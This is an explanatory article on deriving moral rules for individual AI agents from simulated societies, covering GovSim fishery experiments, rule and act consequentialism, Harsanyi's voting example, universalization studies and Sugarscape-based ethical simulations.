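# Deriving Rules for Individual AI Agents from Simulated Societies

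## What it means to derive an agent's rules from a model of society

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents, such as robots and software assistants, behave in morally acceptable ways. In most of this work, a designer picks a moral theory or a set of examples and builds it into one machine. A smaller line of work derives an agent's rules from a model of society. Researchers write a computer model of many agents living together, make those agents follow candidate rules, measure how the society fares under each, and recommend the best-performing rule to people who build real agents. A rule here means any guideline or decision procedure for how a single agent should act, from "take no more than five fish" to a page of written instructions.

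Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, described a young field that "seeks to implement moral decision-making faculties in computers and robots", as distinct from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. They said the field's central difficulty is that engineers build well to a clear specification, and moral behaviour has none. A chess program is good if it wins games, but nobody has written down an equivalent test for a household robot that would be late with its owner's errand if it stopped to help a stranger. Simulated societies are appealing because, without an agreed test of whether an agent is good, they at least give a number for how well a society of such agents does, though that number may not deserve much trust.

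Research on machine ethics still tends to focus on single agents. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) found that designers draw moral guidance from explicit rules, the consequences of acts, ideas of virtue and collections of human judgements, and their survey concentrates on methods for one agent at a time. They describe a robot controller that simulates the results of every action open to the robot and scores the danger to a nearby human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). That controller simulates the robot's next act, whereas deriving rules from a society means simulating, before anyone deploys the agent, a whole population that lives under a rule.

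The usual tool is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual agents act by their own rules and their interactions produce the state of the whole society, called the aggregate outcome. The modeller specifies the agents, their rules, who meets whom and what surroundings they share, but not the aggregate outcome. The classic case is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, which he first worked out with coins on graph paper. Its neighbourhoods segregated even though the individuals in them were fairly tolerant, which nobody could have predicted from one resident's preferences. Epidemiologists used larger models of the same family to inform public-health measures against Covid-19.

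### Two meanings of "bottom-up"

Machine ethicists and modellers of societies both talk about "bottom-up" approaches, and they mean different things.

For machine ethicists, the phrase describes where an individual agent's morals come from. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach set out the standard division in *Artificial morality* (2005). In a top-down design, an engineer encodes an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative, and the agent uses it to rank its options. In a bottom-up design, the agent acquires its morals from experience. Zhong and colleagues cite Allen's comparison with a young child, who learns suitable behaviour around other people without learning a theory. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches.

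Modellers call a large-scale pattern bottom-up when it grows out of individual behaviour without a central plan. The agents in such a model can be top-down in the machine ethicist's sense. A programmer may give every agent the same fixed rule, and the society's outcome will still emerge from their behaviour. Conversely, a single robot trained on human judgements learns its morals bottom-up in the ethicist's sense, even though no society is involved.

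The meanings overlap in artificial evolution, where programs that score well leave modified copies of themselves in the next generation. Allen and colleagues listed genetic algorithms, which work this way, among the bottom-up strategies for giving software moral skill. The review of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also classes evolution and machine learning as bottom-up. If each program's score depends on how it fares among the others, individual morals and social order develop together. In other cases, it is safer to call an agent's morals "learned" and a society's condition "emergent."

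### The individual and the collective realm

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, distinguish an individual realm from a collective one, and this distinction matters more for the method. The individual realm concerns one agent's moral reasoning. Their work there includes logic programs that judge whether an agent may divert a runaway trolley, by checking whether the resulting harm is a means to the good end or only a side effect. The collective realm concerns how norms emerge in populations of much simpler agents, which barely reason and choose from a fixed set of actions.

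One of their examples shows how different the questions are. Agents play a repeated game, sometimes defect by mistake, and follow the rule "apologise and pay compensation". A population of only apologisers can sustain perfect cooperation. If it also includes agents that accept compensation but never pay it, the benefit disappears unless players commit to terms before the game begins. The merit of the rule therefore depends on which other agents are in the population, and even a close study of one apologiser's reasoning would not reveal this.

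Pereira and Saptawijaya consider it a fundamental question whether results about reasoning individuals carry over to populations, and vice versa. They cite early work that found a broad class of situations where this holds for certain learning methods, but they leave the general case open. Anyone who derives an agent's rules from a simulated society assumes that results carry over from the population to the individual, because they score the population but give the rule to an individual.

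In *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) asked whether a society would be well coordinated and put human wellbeing first if each agent behaved ethically and could judge the ethics of the others. They report Ugo Pagallo's answer that it would not, because such a society also needs rules about its social norms and further rules for changing those rules as circumstances change. If he is right, even a perfect list of rules for individuals would leave out rules that the group needs.

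### The method in five steps

The procedure resembles rule consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those whose general acceptance has the best results. It uses a computer simulation instead of a philosopher's imagination to predict those results, and it can fail at every step.

1. State the candidate rules. The best rule may be missing from the list.
2. Give them to simulated agents. A program needs an exact version of each rule, and the exact version may differ from what anyone meant.
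3. Run the society. The model may leave out whatever makes the rule succeed or fail in the real world, which is the problem of validation.
4. Score the society with an outcome measure. A society can score well and still be one that nobody would choose to live in.
5. Hand the winning rule to real agents. They will share the world with people and machines that follow other rules, or none.

An outcome measure is the number by which a researcher judges a simulated society, such as survival, total wealth or equality. Researchers make much of their ethical judgment when they choose this measure, often without much discussion. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulated commons called GovSim, in which agents running on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) share a resource that regrows. They report several measures, including how long the resource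 lasts, how much the agents collect and how equally they share it, because they hold that one cannot track the state of such a society with a single number.

The study's results support this. Agents running on Llama-3-70B, an open model, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, yet scored 90.7 out of 100 for equality. Agents running on GPT-4o, the best model in the study, often made the resource last the full year and scored 94.4. A researcher who looked only at equality would have seen little difference between the two societies.

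Survival alone can be just as misleading. *Kant-Q* (2026) replays GovSim's fishery with simple learning programs in place of language models. In one comparison, the lake lasted all 12 months and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each. But equality was only 0.70 out of a possible 1, and agents took more than a sustainable share in 16% of their monthly turns. The lake also survived under the Kant-Q algorithm, which learns one action for all agents, and every agent caught the same 120 tons.

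### A fishery taken through all five steps

GovSim's lake makes a good worked example because anyone can check it by hand. In the original, five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that limit. Let ten agents share 100 fish instead, and keep the regrowth. If $S_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $H_t$ is the total catch, then

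$$S_{t+1} = \min\bigl(100,\; 2(S_t - H_t)\bigr).$$

This is a social dilemma: each agent gains by taking more, and all of them lose if all do it.

Two candidate rules are "take 5 fish a month" and "take 6 fish a month". These rules are trivial to write as code, which is rarely true of moral rules. In each run of the simulated society, all ten agents follow the same rule. The society is considered to fail in the first month that the lake holds fewer fish than the agents set out to take.

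If each takes 5 fish, the catch is 50 and the remaining 50 double to 100, so the stock can last indefinitely. If each takes 6, the catch is 60 and the remaining 40 double to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which double to 40, too few for a third catch of 60. Experiments with language models show a similar split. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that runs typically collapsed within one or two months when the first harvest exceeded 70% of the stock, while groups that began below 50% lasted the full 12 months. A first catch of 70 leaves 30, which double to 60, too few for a second catch of 70.

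Measured by total catch, the society that takes 6 is ahead after three months, with 60 + 60 + 40 = 160 fish against 150, but behind after four, with 160 against 200. The ranking reverses because the researcher ran the model for one more month, and nothing in the simulation determines how long the run should be.

With a sensible horizon, "take 5" wins, and ten real agents receive it as their rule. Nine follow it, but one takes 6, perhaps out of greed or because a different company built it. This is called partial compliance, meaning that only some members of the society follow the rule. The agents now catch 51 fish a month, and the stock at the start of each month is 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38. In the sixth month, the lake has too few fish for the agents to catch 51.

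The stock collapses surprisingly fast because any shortfall doubles every month. Under the equation, the stock holds steady when the catch is half its size, so a steady catch of 51 needs a stock of 102. The lake starts 2 fish short of that, and the shortfall grows to 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64. A catch of 60 needs a stock of 120, so the shortfall starts at 20 and grows to 40 and then 80. Cutting the excess catch from ten fish to one therefore delays the collapse by only three months.

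Real agents would react, but these ten do not. Piatti and colleagues tested agents that could. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a way of sharing for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to limit itself to a sustainable catch. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five runs in each of three settings, so survival fell from eight runs to five out of 15.

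The lake can also change after the rule is issued. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) puts five agents that each need 7 units a month on a lake whose capacity shrinks from 100 to 56. At a capacity of 100, a full lake can yield 50 units a month, more than the 35 the agents need in total. At 56, it can yield only 28, so no way of sharing the catch feeds everyone.

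The candidate rules so far differ in content, 5 fish or 6, but rules can also differ in form. Suppose each agent takes 5% of the current stock instead of 5 fish, and one agent takes 6%. Together they take 51% and the remaining 49% doubles, so the stock shrinks by 2% a month. After a year the lake still holds about 78 fish. Content still matters, because if all ten agents take 6%, the stock shrinks by 20% a month and only about 7 fish are left after a year. But one agent's excess no longer depletes the lake in half a year, because everyone's catch falls with the stock.

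The rule does better still if each agent takes a tenth of whatever the lake holds above 50, and nothing when it holds less. If one agent then takes an extra fish every month, the stock drops and settles at 98, or at 80 if all ten do.

| What the agents do | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take 5 fish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
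| All take 6 fish | 100 | 80 | 40, fails | | | |
| Nine take 5 fish, one takes 6 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38, fails |
| Nine take 5%, one takes 6% | 100 | 98 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| All take a tenth of the stock above 50, one takes a fish extra | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

In a full lake where everyone complies, the rules "5 fish", "5%" and "a tenth of the surplus" all have each agent take 5 fish, so every outcome measure scores them the same. An example run in *Theory of Scene* (2026), a paper on coordination among language-model agents, is ambiguous in the same way. Five agents on GovSim's lake each asked for 10 tons in the first month, which does not show whether an agent is following a rule of 10 tons or a fifth of what can regrow. The rules produce different results only when something goes wrong. If disease cuts the stock to 60, agents that take 5 fish each leave 10,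 which double to 20, and the society fails the next month. Agents that take 5% each keep the stock at 60 indefinitely. Agents that take a tenth of the surplus catch one fish each, leave 50, and have a full lake a month later.

The sturdier forms of the rule, which better protect the lake from a cheat, require the agent to know the stock before it can act. They also let a cheat catch more than it would by complying. An agent that complies along with everyone else catches 60 fish over 12 months. If it alone takes 6 a month while the rest take 5, it gets at most 36 before the lake is empty. But it gets about 65 if it takes 6% while the rest take 5%, and about 70 if it takes an extra fish a month under the surplus rule.

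## Asking what would happen if everyone followed the rule

A fisher who cheats under the surplus rule gains by it, and the lake's fish stock barely falls. A simulation may show that a society does best when everyone follows the rule, but that alone gives this fisher no reason to follow it. The argument also needs a claim from moral theory that the results of everyone behaving in a certain way determine how each person ought to behave. Rule consequentialism and Immanuel Kant's idea of universal law supply different versions of this claim, and people easily confuse the two because both begin by imagining that everyone acts alike.

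### Judging acts and judging rules

Consequentialists assess things solely by how good their consequences are, but they disagree about which things to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines act consequentialism as the view that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have resulted in more good. Rule consequentialism uses consequences only to select rules, and those rules determine which acts are wrong.

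Let $V(r,\alpha)$ be the value of a society in which a share $\alpha$ of the members accept rule $r$, and let $R$ be the set of candidate rules. Rule consequentialism selects

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}\,[V(r,\alpha)], \qquad \alpha \text{ close to } 1,$$

and requires each agent to do what $r^{*}$ says. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. A modeller who runs a simulation many times and averages the scores is estimating this quantity. An act consequentialist in the position of agent $i$ instead selects

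$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in A}\; \mathbb{E}\,[V(x, s_{-i})],$$

where $A$ is the set of acts open to that agent and $s_{-i}$ is whatever everyone else is going to do. Both may use the same measure of value. The act consequentialist holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, while the rule consequentialist lets it change along with the agent's own.

Caleb Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* shows why this matters with a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A sheriff can stop a lynch mob from hanging five people by framing one innocent person for murder. If nobody finds out, four more people survive. A society gains enormously from courts that people trust, but no single sheriff creates or destroys that trust, so we miss its value when we evaluate a single act. We include it when we compare a society whose sheriffs frame people with one whose sheriffs don't.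 Simulated societies are good for measuring benefits of this kind.

Few act consequentialists want people to calculate the consequences before every act. Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, gives the reasons in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*. People often don't know what their acts will lead to, finding out takes time, and their mistakes tend to favour themselves. They would also struggle to trust neighbours who might break any promise whenever they calculated that breaking it would do more good. Act consequentialists therefore usually recommend deciding by familiar rules, and they could also be interested in the rule that does best in a simulation. But the simulation would have to test what happens when one agent adopts a rule and everyone else carries on as before, because the rule that does the most good then may not be the one that does the most good when everyone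 adopts it.

There are two main arguments for preferring the rule consequentialist's question. The first is that the goal of morality is to produce good consequences, so the correct moral theory is the one whose acceptance would produce the best consequences. Hooker thinks this confuses a useful belief with a true one. He prefers the second argument, that rule consequentialism fits our firmest convictions, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, and also gives them an impartial justification. On this argument, if a rule that permitted torture won a simulation, that would be a reason to doubt the model or the theory before doubting that torture is wrong.

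A long-standing objection is that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. Whenever stealing would do more good, "don't steal except in this case" is a better rule than "don't steal", and with enough exceptions the best rule just requires the best act every time. Rule consequentialists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they rank rules by the value of teaching and accepting them. People cannot learn an endless list of exceptions, they are tempted to decide that an exception applies, and others stop feeling secure around them. Much of this reply depends on human limits. A program can easily store thousands of exceptions, so for artificial agents the reply depends mostly on whether others could still predict and trust those agents.

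### Harsanyi's voters

The economist John Harsanyi defended rule utilitarianism, the form of rule consequentialism that counts only welfare, with an example about voting. Suppose 1,000 people favour a measure that needs 800 votes to pass. Voting lowers each voter's welfare by 1, and success raises the welfare of each of the 1,000 by 10. These numbers are illustrative. Harsanyi's own version, from a 1982 essay that Vincent Wiegel quotes in *SophoLab* (2007), has 1,000 supporters and 800 expected opponents, so the measure needs 801 votes. The quoted passage doesn't quantify the burden of voting or the benefit of success.

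Suppose a supporter cares about everyone's welfare equally and judges her act by its own effects. Her vote changes the result only if exactly 799 others vote, and then it is worth 10,000 to the group. Otherwise it just lowers the group's total by 1. She should therefore vote only if she puts the chance of exactly 799 others voting above 1 in 10,000. If she expects everyone else to vote, or nobody else, she stays at home. If all 1,000 supporters expect nobody else to vote, the measure fails and the total is 0. None of them has made a mistake by the act utilitarian's standard, because each did the best thing available given what the others did. This happens even though none of them is selfish. A selfish supporter would vote only if she put the chance above 1 in 10.

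A rule utilitarian compares whole societies. "Everyone votes" yields 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 and "nobody votes" yields 0, so everyone votes. Harsanyi drew this conclusion with a proviso, "if mixed strategies are not allowed". A mixed strategy is a rule that leaves the choice of act to chance, and here it does better, because 200 of the 1,000 votes are wasted. Ideally exactly 800 people would vote, for a total of 9,200. But if the supporters are identical and cannot confer, any rule that sends one of them home sends them all home. They can differ in what they do only by tossing a weighted coin. If each votes with probability $p$, the expected total is

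$$V(p) = 10{,}000 \cdot \Pr[N_p \ge 800] \;-\; 1{,}000\,p,$$

where $N_p$ is the number who turn out. Setting $p$ at 0.80 produces 800 votes on average, but the measure then fails nearly half the time and the expected total is only about 4,400. At 0.84 the average turnout is 840, the measure fails about once in 3,000 votes, and the expected total is about 9,157. No other probability, to two decimal places, does better. Harsanyi's threshold of 801 would lower the figure by about 1.

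At that probability, the chance that exactly 799 others vote is about 1.1 in 10,000, so the expected benefit of one more vote almost exactly equals the burden of casting it. An act utilitarian among people following the randomised rule would therefore have practically no reason to break it, but she would have a reason to break "everyone votes", since her own vote would be unnecessary. However, judging acts one at a time also gives no individual a reason to start voting in a society where nobody votes, and it offers the voters no way to get from there to a better outcome.

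### Programming the voters

Wiegel turned the example into software for his doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. He found that he could not program act utilitarians as Harsanyi described them, because each agent's decision depended on what the others intended, and their intentions depended on its own, so the reasoning never ended. To solve this, he gave every agent a random initial leaning and let the agents meet twice in random groups before each vote, where they could ask about one another's intentions for a small fee. If an agent's side won, the agent scored 40 for voting and 50 for staying away. If its side lost, it scored 0 for voting and 10 for staying away.

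Harsanyi's act-utilitarian rule, which is to vote only if your vote will be decisive, failed as he predicted. Agents using it never won, even when they were the majority. Wiegel then tried a rule under which an agent votes if the expected turnout on its side is well short of what the side needs, stays away if it is well above, and does what it was already inclined to do if it is close. Once "close" meant within about 3.5 votes either way, act utilitarians with a majority nearly always won.

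In one run, 48 act utilitarians faced 32 rule utilitarians, who always voted, in six successive votes. The act utilitarians averaged 243 points, and a majority of rule utilitarians would have earned 240. Individual act utilitarians scored between 228 and 288, whereas rule utilitarians all score the same. An agent earns 288 if it stays away from all six votes, its side wins each time, and it spends 12 points on enquiries, so the act utilitarians must have won every vote. Their average implies that about 36 of the 48 voted each time. The points they saved by skipping a few unnecessary votes slightly exceeded the points they spent on enquiries. If each enquiry had taken 1.25 points instead of 1, the advantage would have disappeared.

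Wiegel concluded that act and rule utilitarianism lie on one scale, with act utilitarianism doing better where information is easy to get. His result is a weaker reply to Harsanyi than it looks. If an agent sticks to its plan to vote when its side already expects enough votes, it isn't clear that the agent is judging its act by its effects. Wiegel also grants that if the margin widens to half the population, the forgiving rule turns into "always vote", and he concedes that he did not let the rule utilitarians randomise. With his payoffs, 48 rule utilitarians who each voted with probability 0.83 would average about 249 points over six votes without asking each other anything, which is more than either group scored.

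### Kant's question and the psychology of "what if everyone did that?"

Kant's test, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), also imagines that everyone acts alike, but it doesn't measure outcomes. The agent states its maxim, meaning the principle it acts on and its purpose, and asks whether it could will that maxim as a universal law. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man couldn't get a loan by making one.

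The test passes or fails one maxim at a time and does not rank those that pass. "Drive on the left" and "drive on the right" both pass. So do "take 4 fish" and "take 5 fish", although taking 5 would score higher in a simulation that counts the catch. A simulation might help a Kantian find out what would happen to lending in a world of false promises, but neither the simulation nor a high score for total welfare can show whether a person could will such a world without contradiction.

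Universalization, or asking "what if everyone did that?", needs a qualification in either theory. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, yet becoming a dentist is permissible. Psychologists who study universalization therefore ask what would happen if everyone felt *at liberty* to act in a certain way. This version permits dentistry, because most people who are free to become dentists won't do so.

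*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people ask this question without being prompted. In the study's game, eight characters queue for water, and one leaves the queue and heads straight for it. The researchers showed 49 people 39 maps, which varied in the number of wells, the width of the entrances and the space around the water, and asked how acceptable it was for that character to leave the queue. For each map, they also simulated a society in which all eight characters were free to leave. Each simulated character planned the shortest path to the water, treated the others as obstacles and planned again at each step. The researchers averaged five runs per map and compared the time everyone needed with the time they would have needed in the queue.

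On one map, the queue-jumper slipped into a narrow path and slightly improved both total welfare and equality, yet people judged the act wrong. If everyone had rushed for that path, they would all have been worse off. Across the maps, the simulated result of everyone leaving the queue correlated with the moral ratings at 0.65. The queue-jumper's real effect on total welfare correlated somewhat better, at 0.73. A statistical model that combined the simulation with four measures of real effects reached 0.89, against 0.84 without the simulation. Universalization therefore improves the prediction, but actual outcomes already account for much of it. At the individual level, universalization helped predict the ratings of 64% of participants.

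A second group of 50 people estimated directly how much better or worse off everyone would be if all felt free to leave. Their estimates correlated with the simulation at 0.84, so the simple model captured most of what people imagine. However, Kwon and colleagues found that people's estimates for the same map shifted with how well the one queue-jumper's move had turned out. The study is evidence about how people make these judgements, and nearly all of its participants were raised in the United States. It suggests that a simulation could help a robot predict which exceptions to a rule people will tolerate, a more modest use than finding out which are right.

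The study also separates two steps that the word "universalization" covers. People first imagine the society, then judge it by some standard. Harsanyi would use total welfare, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon would ask whether the society is acceptable to each individual in it, and Kant looked for consistency. Kwon and colleagues tried several standards and found that total welfare predicted the ratings best, though the harm done to those who ended up slower predicted them almost as well.

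### Universalization as a prompt

Piatti and colleagues tried the same idea on the language models of 2024. They suspected that most of their simulated fisheries collapsed because the models did not predict what would happen if every agent took as much as it could. So they added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer with the warning, and the agents collected 29 more units. These averages cover three settings (the fishery, a shared pasture and a polluted river) but exclude two combinations of model and setting in which the resource already lasted the full year without the warning.

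It is less clear that universalization caused the gain. The stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents received the result of the calculation along with the moral idea. Many of them needed that result. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch in isolation, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Resources lasted longest for the models that could work out the limit when told to assume that everyone harvests equally, and this skill accounted for 76% of the variation in survival. A prompt that gave the limit without mentioning everyone else would show how much the number alone helps, and asking "what if everyone did this?" without giving the limit would show whether the models can universalize. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* uses the same sentence to test the claim, so it does not separate the two explanations.

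### How many people accept the rule?

All of this assumes that everyone follows the rule, or that everyone feels free to break it. In a real population some people won't comply, and rule consequentialists have argued for decades about how to allow for them. If we choose the rules that would be best if absolutely everyone accepted them, we leave out rules about punishment, because teaching those rules takes effort and they bring no benefit when everyone complies. Hooker instead supposes that an overwhelming majority accepts the code, say 90% of each new generation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the figure should be high enough to keep the idea of a morality for everyone and low enough to leave a real need for rules about offenders, but choosing 90% over 89% or 91% is partly arbitrary.

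Harsanyi's voters show how much can depend on the choice. Suppose that only some of the 1,000 supporters accept a rule and the rest stay at home. With the payoffs used above, four candidate rules produce these expected totals:

| Rule | 100% accept it | 90% accept it | 75% accept it | Average over all levels from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always vote | 9,000 | 9,100 | −750 | about 1,500 |
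| Vote with probability 0.92 | 9,080 | 9,168 | −690 | about 850 |
| Vote with probability 0.84 | 9,157 | −756 | −630 | about 60 |
| Never vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule that works best when everyone accepts it does very badly at 90% acceptance, because only about 756 people vote, too few for the measure to pass. At 90% acceptance the best rule is to vote with probability 0.92, and at 75% it is not to vote at all.

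The last column follows a proposal by the philosopher Michael Ridge, known as variable-rate rule utilitarianism. Ridge avoids picking a percentage by averaging a rule's expected value over every level of acceptance:

$$\bar V(r) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,[V(r,\alpha)]\, d\alpha.$$

By this standard "always vote" wins easily because it allows for many absentees, although it is not the best rule at 100%, 90% or 75%. Averaging avoids an arbitrary percentage but gives a world where 3% accept the rule as much weight as one where 93% do, which is hard to justify if nobody expects acceptance as low as 3%. Hooker and Guy Fletcher have defended the fixed rate against Ridge.

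Neither approach specifies what people outside the majority do, though Holly Smith pointed out in 2010 that this also matters. The table's figures assume they stay at home. If the 10% who reject "vote with probability 0.84" always vote, the average turnout is 856 and the total rises from −756 to about 9,144. So a claim that a rule is best "at 90% acceptance" is incomplete unless it specifies what the other 10% do. A modeller who builds a mixed population has to specify this to run the program.

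More recent rule consequentialists, including Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller, prefer to ask which code would have the best results if we *taught* it to everyone. Some people would learn it well, some would learn a distorted version and some would ignore it, so we would have to predict the acceptance rate. In principle, this approach suits simulation well, since the modeller can include the teaching and see who complies, but the result is only as reliable as the model of how people learn.

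The effort of teaching rules can also change which one ranks best. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding code is worth 5 units more than a simple one once people have accepted it, but teaching it subtracts 7 units, while teaching the simple one subtracts 1. The simple code is therefore better by 1 unit overall. A simulation that starts with every agent already following the rule leaves out the effort of teaching it. That omission may be small when a company installs the rule in its own machines, but it is serious if people also have to learn to live by the rule.

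### The ideal-world objection

Derek Parfit raised a related problem in 2011. If everyone accepted the rule "never use violence", there would be no violence, and things would plausibly go as well as they could. A theory that selects whichever rule would be best if everyone accepted it therefore requires pacifism, even of people who live among murderers. Perl adds that pacifists too should dislike this argument, because it makes the violence that actually occurs irrelevant to whether anyone may use force.

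The natural fix, adding an exception such as "never use violence unless others do", does not answer Parfit's objection to the universal version. If everyone accepts either rule, nobody attacks, so the exception never applies and the two rules score the same. The theory then doesn't determine whether pacifism is required. The fishing rules that tied in a full lake had the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses a similar exception in reply to another old objection, that rule consequentialists would stick to their rules in a catastrophe. It says the best code includes a rule to prevent disaster even by breaking other rules.

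Assuming that only 90% of people accept a rule breaks the tie, provided that some of the other 10% are violent. Parfit's broader solution was to require the rules that do best at any level of adherence. This excludes pacifism, which does badly when only a few people practise it.

Gideon Rosen answered with a deliberately silly example in which a gremlin will cause a catastrophe if everyone ever accepts a decent morality, but will do nothing if everyone adopts the morality of the Roman aristocracy under Caligula. People never reach agreement, so the gremlin never acts, but its existence still changes which rules would be best if everyone accepted them. The universal version of the theory would therefore permit people to beat their slaves, and Rosen argues that Parfit's version fails in a similar way. Two people could live identical lives in identical circumstances and have different duties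 only because one of their worlds contains an inactive gremlin.

The objection applies directly to simulations of universal compliance, even without a gremlin. Suppose a lake would flood if all ten fishers kept to their quotas at the same time, perhaps because the fish would clog a dam, but all ten never will. An accurate model would include the flood, which could change the winning rule even though it would never affect what actually happens on the lake.

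One way out is to rely only on patterns of behaviour that actually exist, as Conrad Johnson, Richard Miller and Perl have each proposed. Rosen's gremlin then has no effect while it sleeps. But if it wakes and creates a new disaster for each person who rejects Caligula's morality, the patterns that actually do best are the Roman ones, and the theory seems to make slavery right. Abelard Podgorski combined the two cases into a dilemma, in which sleeping gremlins can change our duties if a theory relies on merely possible patterns, and waking ones can if it relies on actual patterns.

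Perl accepts the argument about sleeping gremlins but rejects the one about waking gremlins as question-begging. The second argument relies on our confidence that no gremlin could make it right to beat a slave. Perl argues that this confidence would be evidence only if it came from what he calls a transparent method of forming moral beliefs, one that reveals how right and wrong would change if the facts about consequences changed. He argues that rule consequentialists must already deny that we have such a method. If we did, anyone convinced of rule consequentialism could work backwards from their moral convictions to the effects of different rules. A development economist studying whether people take more risks under a rule that forbids sacrificing their toes without consent, even to save a life, would then have to treat a philosopher's intuitions as data. Perl thinks the economist obviously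 need not do so.

He borrows a possible explanation from John Stuart Mill. Communities learned over many generations which rules work, and individuals inherited the conclusions without the evidence. Those conclusions fit a world without gremlins, so our certainty about gremlins is like seeing a pencil in a glass of water, which still looks bent after we know it is straight.

If Perl is right, a rule that wins in a simulation may be correct even though it strikes everyone as wrong, because intuitions formed in our world are a poor guide to one with very different facts. But his defence applies only to theories that rely on actual patterns, and a simulation in which everybody follows a new rule shows a pattern that does not exist yet. Perl also concedes that he has not shown rule consequentialism to be true. Hooker's argument needs our convictions to be evidence for the theory. If those convictions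 do not reveal the effects of rules, the theory's supporters still have to explain how they can be evidence, and Perl allows that the supporters may have no answer.

The difficulty grows if nobody can know the effects of rules at all. James Lenman argued in 2000 that even small choices change which people are later born, so nobody can know their long-run effects. A rule about toes might determine whether a future tyrant is born. Perl thinks this argument may defeat rule consequentialism, but he notes that it is easier to make about a single act than about a rule, whose effects statistics may help us estimate.

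## Comparing ethical theories in an artificial society

A researcher who wants statistics on the effects of a moral rule needs whole societies that live by it, but nobody can assign moral theories to human societies. Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, used simulated societies instead. They gave every member of a society the same theory, ran the society for 5,000 rounds and compared it with societies that followed other theories. They concluded that utilitarian societies do far better than egoist or altruist ones. They call the software a digital terrarium and want developers to use the lessons they draw from it. Their group's website, Digital Terraria Lab's *Simulations for Artificial Life and Machine Ethics*, offers the algorithms as free blueprints for people who build autonomous systems.

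### Life on the Sugarscape

The terrarium extends Sugarscape, an agent-based model that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. In its simplest form, agents move around a grid and gather sugar, which stands for wealth. Researchers often use that version to study how wealth is distributed, according to Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Sugarscape*.

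Kremer-Herman and colleagues use a fuller version with two resources, sugar and spice. An agent that walks off one side of the grid reappears on the other. Each cell starts with some amount of each resource, possibly none, and regrows to that level after an agent harvests it. Every agent has a metabolism, the amount of sugar and spice it must eat each round, or timestep. It can see and travel only a limited distance, and it starves when its stores run out.

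Agents also trade, lend, have children, leave inheritances and infect one another with diseases. They belong to tribes, which depend on a string of cultural traits that neighbours can alter, so an agent may change tribe during its life. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski describe the combat rules in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*. An agent can attack only poorer members of other tribes, and it always wins. It moves onto the victim's cell and takes part of the victim's wealth, up to a fixed limit, so for an agent looking for food, that wealth is equivalent to extra sugar on the cell.

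In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2024), an agent's moral theory determines only where it moves, which includes whether it attacks. Trade, lending, reproduction and infection then happen automatically whenever neighbouring agents meet the conditions. A utilitarian agent therefore never decides whether to lend to a starving neighbour or have a child during a famine.

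### How an agent scores a move

On its turn, an agent scores every available move and makes the one with the highest score. An ordinary Sugarscape agent counts the sugar and spice it would collect immediately. Kremer-Herman and colleagues replaced this with a score taken from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness for everyone it affects. For each agent that a move affects, the program calculates

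$$h = cp\,\bigl[\,e(i+d) + \gamma\, e_f(i_f+d_f)\,\bigr].$$

- $h$ is the happiness that the agent gains or loses, which here means sugar and spice.
- $c$ is certainty, or how likely the effect is.
- $p$ is propinquity, or how soon the effect comes.
- $e$ is extent, or how widely the effect spreads among agents.
- $i$ is intensity, or how strong the effect is.
- $d$ is duration, or how long it lasts.
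- $e_f$, $i_f$ and $d_f$ are estimates of the extent, intensity and duration of later effects.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, set at 0.5, so later effects count half as much as immediate ones.

Bentham listed two more features of a pleasure, its tendency to lead to further pleasures and its freedom from later pain. The researchers account for both through the later effects. Bentham never wrote down a formula, and the researchers chose to add intensity to duration. Doubling a pleasure's duration therefore does not double its value, whereas it would if the program multiplied the two.

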